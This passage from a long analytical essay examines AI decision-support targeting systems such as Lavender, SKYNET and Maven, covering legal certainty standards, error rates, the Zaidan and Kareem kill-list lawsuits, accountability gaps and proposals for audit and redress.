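Wolf raises a difficulty for the argument, though not as a defence of Lavender. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to an enemy army, and their uniform is only a proxy, a feature that usually accompanies membership. If proxies could never be enough, soldiers could not lawfully shoot at enemies they recognised by their uniforms. An informant's word and a drone video can mislead too, so all targeting relies on probabilities.

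One reply is that a uniform is an unusually good proxy for being a soldier. Soldiers wear it to show which army they belong to, and their army requires them to. In a conventional war, Wolf writes, the chance that someone in uniform isn't a soldier can be small enough to ignore. Reporters who visit a valley where militants operate aren't signaling that they belong to the militants, and neither are people who change phones, which reportedly raised a person's score in Lavender.

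A score based on months of phone records can't show whether someone is taking part in hostilities tonight. Membership in an armed group lasts longer, so old records can still be useful evidence that someone is a fighter.

On the question of membership, Wolf's point refutes the strictest version of the argument. If careful tests showed that 99.9% of people with a certain combination of records were fighters, it would be strange to reject this evidence just because it was statistical. But before relying on that figure, an army would have to know it and know that it applied to people like the one being assessed. Wolf therefore considers measuring the error rate the first precaution. He adds that if the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't catch the mistakes, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits.

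The duty to verify is another reply, and probably the strongest. Even an officer with good evidence must make a further check if it would be quick and informative. If an army could find out in ten minutes whether a flagged person was a reporter, it would have to do so even if the person's score was 99, unless the delay would cause a serious military disadvantage.

### A percentage or a sliding scale

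Schmitt rejects a fixed threshold of certainty and prefers a sliding scale, which lets an attacker accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. The attacker should also lower the value assigned to the target to account for the chance that the identification is wrong, that the attack will fail, or that it will not have the desired effect. Schmitt says experienced soldiers usually make this assessment intuitively.

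Under the ICRC's guidance, the certainty needed also depends on the circumstances. An attacker should be as certain as is reasonably possible given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do. Neither approach sets a percentage, though the ICRC's puts less emphasis on the target's value.

An army that ranks people by score has to set a numerical threshold, and that threshold implies an error rate even if no one has measured it.

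The value of a further check depends on the existing error rate. If 200 of every 1,000 flagged people are civilians, halving the error rate would remove 100 of them from the list, but if only ten are civilians, it would remove five. Wolf therefore concludes that the law may require a burdensome precaution for a system with the higher error rate but not for one with the lower. Armies can take the burden into account because the law requires only "feasible" precautions, though a wrongly flagged person might object that the mistake is no less serious when fewer people are affected.

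#### A score of 90

To compare the standards, suppose software gives a man a score of 90 out of 100, and tests have shown that 90% of people with this score are fighters. Out of 1,000 people with this score, 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians. This assumption favors the software, since Lavender's scores may not have been probabilities.

The man's phone often calls a newsroom, so he may be a reporter. Suppose 45 of the 900 fighters and 30 of the 100 civilians make such calls. The chance that he is a fighter is then 45 in 75, or 60%. An analyst could search for published articles that match his journeys. Suppose the search would find articles by 2 of the 45 fighters and 20 of the 30 civilians. If it finds articles by this man, the chance that he is a fighter falls to 2 in 22, or about 9%. If it finds none, the chance rises to 43 in 53, or about 81%.

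None of the standards below is defined as a percentage, so the last two columns are judgements about how each would apply if the man posed no immediate threat.

| Standard | Source | May the army attack at 60%, before the search? | May it attack at 81%, if the search finds nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The available information indicates a lawful target | US manual, 2023 | No, because it has skipped a feasible check | Possibly |
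| The officer is "fairly confident" | Schmitt, Hathaway and Lederman's proposal, 2016 | Probably not | Possibly |
| No "substantial doubt" remains | UK manual | No | Probably not |
| "Reasonable certainty" | US rules of engagement in Iraq | No | Probably not |
| "Near certainty" | US counterterrorism strikes | No | No |
| A reasonable attacker would go ahead | Harvard manual on air and missile warfare | No, since a reasonable attacker would search first | Unclear |
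| More certainty for less valuable targets | Schmitt's sliding scale | No, unless he is exceptionally valuable | Only if he is valuable |

Under every standard, the search is worth making because it takes little effort and could change the decision. If it finds articles, no standard permits an attack without strong new evidence. If it finds none, the standards give different answers, and an officer could reach almost any conclusion by choosing among them. Under "near certainty", the army couldn't have attacked him even when the estimate was 90%, before anyone noticed the calls to the newsroom.

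"Reasonable" is also hard to apply consistently. Andersin cites a 2020 study in which academic and military experts could not agree on how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack. The study was about proportionality, the separate rule against excessive civilian harm, but experts might disagree just as much about how much doubt is acceptable.

The sliding scale is the most flexible of these standards, and a simple formula shows what it could permit. Let *p* be the chance that the person is a fighter, *V* the military value of killing a fighter of that rank, and *H* the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. If an army just compared the expected value with the expected harm, it would attack whenever

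*p* > *H* / (*V* + *H*)

When *V* is one-ninth of *H*, *p* must exceed 90%. It must exceed 50% when the two are equal, but only 10% when *V* is nine times *H*, so the army could then attack someone who was very probably a civilian. Schmitt doesn't propose this formula, and his earlier proposal with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman would rule out that result, because it presumed that a person was a civilian whenever the preponderance of the evidence showed that they were.

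A sliding scale can also make a mistaken identification more dangerous. The US unit in Takhar thought it was following a deputy shadow governor. Under a sliding scale, the man's supposed rank would have allowed the unit to attack with less proof that it had identified him correctly, which was what most needed checking.

For a junior militant at home, though, the scale requires high certainty. His military value is low, there is usually time to check, and a mistake would kill a civilian and probably his family. If Israeli officers approved such strikes after 20 seconds and a check for a man's voice, as some have said, those approvals would be hard to justify even under Schmitt's approach.

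### Whether armies can use such systems lawfully

Woodcock and Rehak take the strongest position against Lavender, concluding that its use violates the law of war systematically rather than through occasional mistakes. Woodcock says that everyone who scores above the threshold becomes a target for attack. If so, the army was using the score in place of the verification that the law requires. The army says that its analysts independently check each target. If they do, the case against the software itself is much weaker.

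Andersin concludes, more conditionally, that armies could use such tools lawfully if people verified each recommendation and made the legal assessment themselves. This may require armies to slow down, limit the tasks they give the software, and restrict its use where many civilians are present. She notes an argument that an army with facial recognition may even have to use it as a feasible precaution, but a correct match shows only who someone is.

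Andersin also writes that if 10% of Lavender's 37,000 recommendations were wrong and the army attacked everyone on the list, it would have unlawfully targeted 3,700 people. The error rate alone doesn't establish this, because an attack on a civilian can be an honest and reasonable mistake, and the law judges attackers on the information available to them at the time. But an army that had skipped feasible checks could not rely on this defence. It could even break the law by attacking an actual militant, if it had made no real effort to find out whether the person was one.

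Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, put most of the blame on how armies use these systems. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare, and they think Lavender could in principle pass such a review. The problem arises when an army uses it to produce targets faster than people can properly examine them. They want systems with reasoning that users can inspect, realistic testing, trained operators, and people with the authority to reject a recommendation. They also call for a new review whenever a system's purpose changes, as Maven's did when it went from analysing video to targeting.

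In *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Articles of War, 2026), Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that when software flags a pattern of life as suspicious, the flag shapes the human judgement that follows. In their view, AI may be producing more targets instead of better ones, while states weigh civilian deaths against military advantage before taking precautions that might avoid those deaths. They don't argue that armies should never use AI.

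Defenders of the systems point out that an analyst could do the same work by hand, though usually less quickly and comprehensively (Schmitt, *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Articles of War, 2024). Israeli experts cited in *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Articles of War, 2024) say the software is used only at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and approving a target. Two of them, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe a later stage in which lawyers, operational advisers and senior intelligence officers review each target. If reviewers have the time and evidence to reject bad recommendations, the score is only a starting point for investigation, and few of the critics' arguments apply.

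Wolf also thinks that lawful use is possible, and sees no inherent reason for software to make more mistakes than people do. If tests showed that it made fewer, using it could be a precaution. The same is true of the warning software that CNA proposed. But Wolf would still require the army to take every other feasible precaution.

No treaty deals specifically with these systems. Human Rights Watch prepared *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) for informal exchanges in Geneva that June, which followed a UN General Assembly resolution. The existing rules don't set a minimum time for reviewing a target either. The US manual lets commanders consider the time and resources reasonably available. That makes sense when soldiers are under fire, but limited time and resources are a much weaker excuse when an army has put thousands of people on a list and chosen to assign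 too few analysts to check them.

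## Accountability: who answers for a mistaken strike

An armed force that kills someone by mistake can explain the error, compensate the survivors, punish whoever was at fault and try to prevent the next mistake. Each takes different evidence. Officials can compensate a family if they know only that the strike harmed them, but they have to prove what an officer knew at the time to punish that officer. Preventing another mistake means finding the cause, which may be an old database entry that nobody in the control room saw.

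Assigning blame for a mistaken strike can conflict with learning why it happened. Witnesses say less when they fear punishment, which is why civil aviation authorities investigate accidents separately from any effort to assign blame. An army that asks only whether someone broke the rules may decide that nobody did, and never learn why it killed the wrong person.

### Suing over a secret list

In March 2017, two journalists sued the US government to stop it from killing them by mistake. One was Ahmad Zaidan, whom the NSA's detector had ranked so highly, and the other was Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporting from rebel-held Syria. They believed officials had put them on what their lawsuit called the "Kill List", a list of people the United States had decided it could kill as terrorists. They asked the court to declare the listings unlawful and order the government to remove their names.

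Their complaint made six claims. Three were that the listings were arbitrary, that they broke laws such as those against assassination and war crimes, and that they exceeded the powers Congress had granted after September 11. Two more were constitutional claims that the government had given the men no notice or chance to respond and that it was restricting their freedom to report. The last, made only for Kareem, was that the government was trying to kill an American without due process.

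#### Why the court dismissed Zaidan

A US federal court will hear a claim only from someone with standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The government seemed to accept that being on a kill list would count as an injury, but argued that neither man had shown he was on one.

Zaidan's main evidence was SKYNET. The government objected that he could not rely on a classified document, even one available online. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let him cite it, but in June 2018 she ruled in *Zaidan v. Trump* that it was not enough to support his claim. His argument worked only if everyone SKYNET identified as a potential terrorist was also on the Kill List, she wrote, and she saw "no evidence of fact or logic" for that. He had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States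 had attacked.

No published document shows such a link, but if one exists, the government has it. Zaidan did not appeal.

Zaidan would probably have lost even if he had proved that he was on the list. Collyer dismissed Kareem's claims about arbitrariness and legal authority as "political questions", because deciding them would mean judging whether a military decision was right. Only Kareem's constitutional claims survived, and they depended on his being a US citizen. Zaidan is a citizen of Syria and Pakistan, and foreigners abroad can rarely claim those rights without substantial connections to the United States. The same limit applies to nearly everyone whom a system like SKYNET scores.

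#### How far Kareem got

Kareem's evidence was five explosions in the summer of 2016. Two strikes hit his office building while he was inside. A third hit the place where he had been setting up an interview, just after he had climbed a nearby hill. A missile destroyed his crew's vehicle while he sat in another, and a blast went off a few yards from his car. He said a drone had fired one of the missiles and that it was a Hellfire, a type the United States uses.

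The government replied that he was working on a battlefield where many forces were dropping bombs. Collyer agreed that this might be the explanation. But at that stage he needed only a plausible account, even if another was more likely, so she let his constitutional claims proceed.

The two sides then negotiated for two months. The government offered to read a written submission from Kareem and consider it if officials had decided, or were considering, whether to target him. He declined and asked to see the government's information first so that he could rebut it. His refusal is understandable, because he didn't know what he was accused of, but he gave up what may have been his only chance to put his side to those officials.

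In January 2019 the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure could endanger national security. The acting defense secretary and the director of national intelligence argued that telling people whether they were targets could help them escape and could expose intelligence sources. Collyer read their classified statements and dismissed the case that September. She explained in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) that Kareem had to prove that the United States had targeted him, and that the privilege covered information about whether it had.

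Kareem had suggested letting lawyers with security clearances handle the evidence, as they do in some criminal trials. Collyer answered that those procedures exist for defendants, and Kareem was the plaintiff. If the government prosecuted him for terrorism, it would have to disclose any evidence material to his defence or drop the charges, so an American facing prosecution has a better chance of seeing the evidence than one the government is trying to kill.

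Kareem appealed. The legal website FindLaw reported that, at the hearing in November 2020, Judge Patricia Millett called the government's position "extraordinary" because it would let officials decide on their own to kill US citizens. But in January 2021 she and two colleagues ruled against him on a different ground. Henderson (2021), in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Haspel*, wrote for the court that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States carried out any of the strikes or that any were aimed at him.

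Kareem's lawyers had weakened the claim that the missile was a Hellfire by conceding that nobody could be certain what it was. Russia and the Syrian government were bombing the same areas, and the Syrian government routinely killed journalists. Because Kareem's news organisation broadcast the views of that government's enemies, the judges thought the Syrian government was the more likely attacker. They set aside the state secrets ruling without deciding whether it was correct. Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021 and gave no reason.

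#### The circle

To challenge a listing, a person must first show that it exists. Only the government holds the proof, which it can withhold as a state secret.

Relatives who wait until after a strike to sue face other obstacles. Nasser al-Aulaqi sued in 2010 to stop the United States from killing his son Anwar, an American whom officials called an al-Qaeda leader. A judge dismissed the case, and a drone killed Anwar in Yemen in 2011. Al-Aulaqi then sued over the killing and lost again, because the courts had never allowed damages claims against officials in such a case. Relatives of two Yemenis killed by a drone in 2012 also sued. The trial judge dismissed their claims as political questions, and the appeals court agreed in 2017, according to the opinion on FindLaw. In Britain, Habib Rahman's claim over the Takhar strike failed for lack of evidence about an agency that keeps its work secret.

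The judges had reasons for caution. Confirming a listing would warn a real militant, and confirming only when someone was not listed would soon reveal who was. Henderson also worried about allowing a lawsuit from anyone who owned a phone, knew some militants and had been near several explosions in a war zone. That description fits thousands of people who were never targets, as well as the reporters whom software is most likely to flag.

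### What inquiries have delivered

With the courts largely closed, victims depend on the military's own inquiries. The table shows the public results for some US strikes.

| Strike | Explanation | Payment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Redacted investigation published within seven months | $6,000 per death, $3,000 per injury | Administrative penalties for 16 people, no criminal charges |
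| Barisha, 2019 | Survivor's claim rejected, second review unreleased | None known | None known |
| Kabul, 2021 | Error admitted after 19 days | Offered, with help to relocate | None |
| Three strikes in Yemen, 2025 | Deaths acknowledged 16 months later | Reportedly ruled out | None known |
| Minab school, 2026 | Report still unpublished in October | None known | None known |

The fullest explanations came in cases where outsiders already had strong evidence. Médecins Sans Frontières could say what had happened in its own hospital at Kunduz, and reporters used footage from a charity's security cameras to reconstruct the driver's day in Kabul, but there were no such records for the three farm workers on a dark road in Syria.

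Payments are the easiest remedy because the United States can make them *ex gratia*, without admitting legal fault, but they can still depend on politics. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Congress in August 2026 that US operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025. According to Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, the department deemed condolence payments "not appropriate" for any of the victims in Yemen. Singh and Ali (2026) report that all the recorded deaths came from three strikes there in April 2025. These strikes are evidence of how the military treats survivors, but they don't show how often software misidentifies people, because no public account links them to movement analysis.

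The official count may still rise, because Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Brown University's Costs of War Project counted 208 civilian deaths in Yemen from US strikes during President Trump's second term, 55 more than the Pentagon did. The incidents under assessment could account for the difference. Such corrections can take years. Hiru News notes that the same report to Congress added a teenage boy whom a US strike had killed in Somalia in 2018.

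#### The US civilian-harm programme

The United States' main attempt to prevent mistaken strikes was the plan it adopted in 2022, after the Kabul strike. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 officials had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. They had issued a department-wide policy, restarted training for "red teams" whose job includes challenging mistaken identifications, and nearly finished a database for recording civilian harm in a standard form.

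That month, two senior officials proposed abolishing or greatly shrinking the programme's central office. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The Army ended funding for the database and the red-team instructors, and many of the specialists left. The central office shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026), and is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant might help nine people assess more cases, but it can't supply witness statements and strike records that nobody has collected.

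Some of the programme's problems predated the cuts. The inspector general found that the programme's steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which tasks. The military's Joint Staff was also supposed to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for degrees of certainty. The inspector general thought the Joint Staff's work fell short of the plan's intent, though the Joint Staff disagreed. Without shared terms, an analyst who writes "likely" and a commander who reads it may have quite different probabilities in mind.

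The cuts have also made it harder to explain errors. In May 2026, on the day the inspector general's findings became public, the commander of the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026).

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm to civilians over the previous year. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) likewise argues that the retreat contributed to more deaths and left victims without redress. This is plausible, but the Pentagon's count of civilian deaths rose from two in 2024 to 153 in 2025 partly because the United States fought a much larger air campaign in Yemen. The top commanders whom Hegseth polled in 2025 all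 wanted to keep the programme intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partly restoring it.

#### Israel's investigations

The Israeli army has a fact-finding body that examines suspected violations and reports to the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The Military Advocate General's office also advises the army on what it may lawfully attack, so its lawyers can end up judging operations they helped approve.

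Investigations seldom lead to punishment. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, looked at 52 cases of alleged wrongdoing in Gaza and the West Bank that the Israeli army had said it would examine between October 2023 and June 2025. Only one had led to a known prison sentence. The army had closed seven without finding fault, and 39 had no reported outcome. The group relied on English-language news, and some of the cases may still be open. But CPJ reported a similar pattern in 2023, finding that Israeli forces had killed at least 20 journalists in 22 years and that nobody had been charged over any of the deaths.

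The army acted much faster after it killed the World Central Kitchen workers, several of whom came from allied countries. Within four days it had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. Palestinian families in Gaza have little chance of a similar response. Israeli law bars most of them from suing over military action, and the Supreme Court upheld that bar in 2022. Intelligence officers have said the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants. If so, many mistakes would never have reached an investigator.

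### Does AI leave nobody responsible?

Some philosophers think learning machines create a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour when they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from data may behave in ways neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so blaming either would be unfair, and blaming the machine would be pointless. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

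Decision-support systems are different because a person approves each attack. But responsibility can still be hard to assign when many people each contribute a small part. An analyst may trust the score, a commander may trust the analyst, and the developers may say they only built a tool for analysts. After the Minab strike, officials said staff had expected Maven to flag old records, while Palantir said it was not responsible for the data. Human Rights Watch warns of an "accountability gap" that opaque software and secret contracts make worse.

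The best reply is that people made the choices that produced the error, and an army can identify those people. The table lists those choices for a system like Lavender.

| Choice | Who can answer for it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to count as a militant | Senior commanders and their lawyers | The written definition and any changes |
| Which known cases to train on | Data scientists, and the officers who supplied the names | The list of training cases |
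| The score that makes someone a potential target | Whoever set the threshold | A dated log of thresholds |
| What reviewers must check, and for how long | The commander who approved the procedure | The orders and the recorded review times |
| Whether to attack this person | The approving officer | The file as it stood at that moment |

The software's unpredictability is a poor excuse for most of these choices. It may be impossible to explain why Lavender gave a particular man a high score, but officers reportedly knew that about one flag in ten was wrong. Suppose a commander authorises 50 strikes from such a list without further checks. Each officer who approves a single strike can believe it is 90% likely to be correct. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the commander can be almost certain that at least one strike will hit someone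 who is not a militant.

Moral responsibility doesn't always bring legal liability, though. Attacking civilians is generally a war crime only if it is deliberate. General Joseph Votel of Central Command said the Kunduz strike was not a war crime because the crew had not meant to hit a hospital. Under Article 86 of the First Additional Protocol, commanders can be liable for failing to stop their subordinates' violations. But if each subordinate made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime for the commander to stop. Prosecutors would have to argue that adopting a method with a known error rate was itself criminal, and that argument is largely untested. This gap in criminal law existed before AI, but software widens it by letting an army make many individually excusable mistakes at once.

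A state can owe compensation even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay for violations where the case demands it. But an honest and reasonable mistake may not be a violation, in which case the family would get nothing. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for certain harm in war without anyone having to prove a crime. This would help survivors and give armies a financial reason to measure their errors, although a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of fighting.

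### What suppliers can do

Companies that supply these systems can also contribute to a mistake. Human Rights Watch points to the UN's guiding principles on business, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take more care in a conflict, though the principles aren't legally binding.

Microsoft's experience shows that a supplier can fail to notice much of what a customer does with its technology. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Intelligence sources said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes. Microsoft investigated again, reviewing its own business records but not the customer's files, and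 found evidence supporting parts of the report. In September it cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services.

This was a real and unusual consequence for a large technology company to impose on a military customer, but it came after the harm, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. Microsoft couldn't say whether any particular recording had led to a death.

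Anthropic tried to set limits in advance by asking the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a divided appeals court upheld the designation, accepting the argument that a supplier's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

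Neither of Anthropic's conditions would have covered target recommendations that a person approves. Human Rights Watch notes that US forces reportedly used Claude within Maven for such recommendations in Iran. Suppliers could instead build their software to record how customers use it, which would leave the military in control but make mistakes easier to trace.

### Making errors traceable

To explain a mistaken strike, an investigator needs to know what data the software used and what its users saw at the time. The system would have to save each person's score, the threshold in force, the software version and the data behind the score. It should also record who reviewed the file, for how long, and what other evidence they consulted. Saving only the final target is not enough, because later data may change the score. The database that the US Army abandoned could have shown whether software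 had flagged the people killed if it had been linked to such a log.

Auditors also need to examine flagged people, including those who were never attacked. They could test a detector on people they already know are innocent. If SKYNET flagged 5% of reporters, a test on 200 known reporters would produce about ten flags. At the average rate of 0.008%, the test would almost certainly produce none. It would require few resources, but the auditors would have to keep the list of reporters secret.

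Published error rates would let outsiders judge an army's claims if the army also explained how it counted. Suppose auditors examine 100 strikes and confirm that 60 killed fighters and 10 killed civilians by mistake, but cannot identify the dead in the other 30. The error rate is then between 10% and 40%. An army that reports 10% has assumed that all the unidentified dead were fighters.

Armies will object that such figures help their enemies, and publishing a threshold or a list of features might teach militants how to avoid being flagged. An overall error rate reveals much less, and inspectors with security clearances could check the secret details. The Pentagon's inspector general already does this, publishing reports with the sensitive passages removed. But an inspector can't force change, and the Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with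 the law on civilian harm.

The hardest reform is creating a way to challenge a listing. US law gives an organisation designated as a terrorist group 30 days to ask a court to review the designation. Kareem asked for similar protection for people on the Kill List, and Collyer replied that only Congress could provide it. People on the UN's al-Qaeda sanctions list can petition an independent ombudsperson, who gathers information and recommends whether to remove them. This is only a partial model, because that list is public. For a secret list, a reviewer with access to the files could accept submissions from anyone and correct mistakes without confirming who was listed. A reporter could send in published work and an editor's phone number, much as the government invited Kareem to do, but the reviewer would be independent of the agencies that chose the targets.

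This might have helped Zaidan, whose name stayed in US files for years. It would do little for a man in Gaza whom an officer might add to a list in the morning and bomb that night. He depends on the checks the army makes before it fires.

### The UN talks

No treaty requires any of these measures. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Governments, companies and campaigners could compare views there but could not set binding rules.

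In its submission, Human Rights Watch called for traceable systems, public information about how armies use AI, and accessible ways for victims to seek redress. It also asked states to develop common practices for audits and post-attack reviews. It wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until such safeguards exist. That goes well beyond what the main military powers have accepted. Earlier declarations, including one the United States launched in 2023, refer mostly to "responsible" use, which the organisation considers too vague.

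The submission does not specify which scores an army should log or what error rate it should publish, so states would still have to negotiate both. Other talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons. A treaty limited to those would not cover Lavender or Maven as long as a person formally approves each strike.
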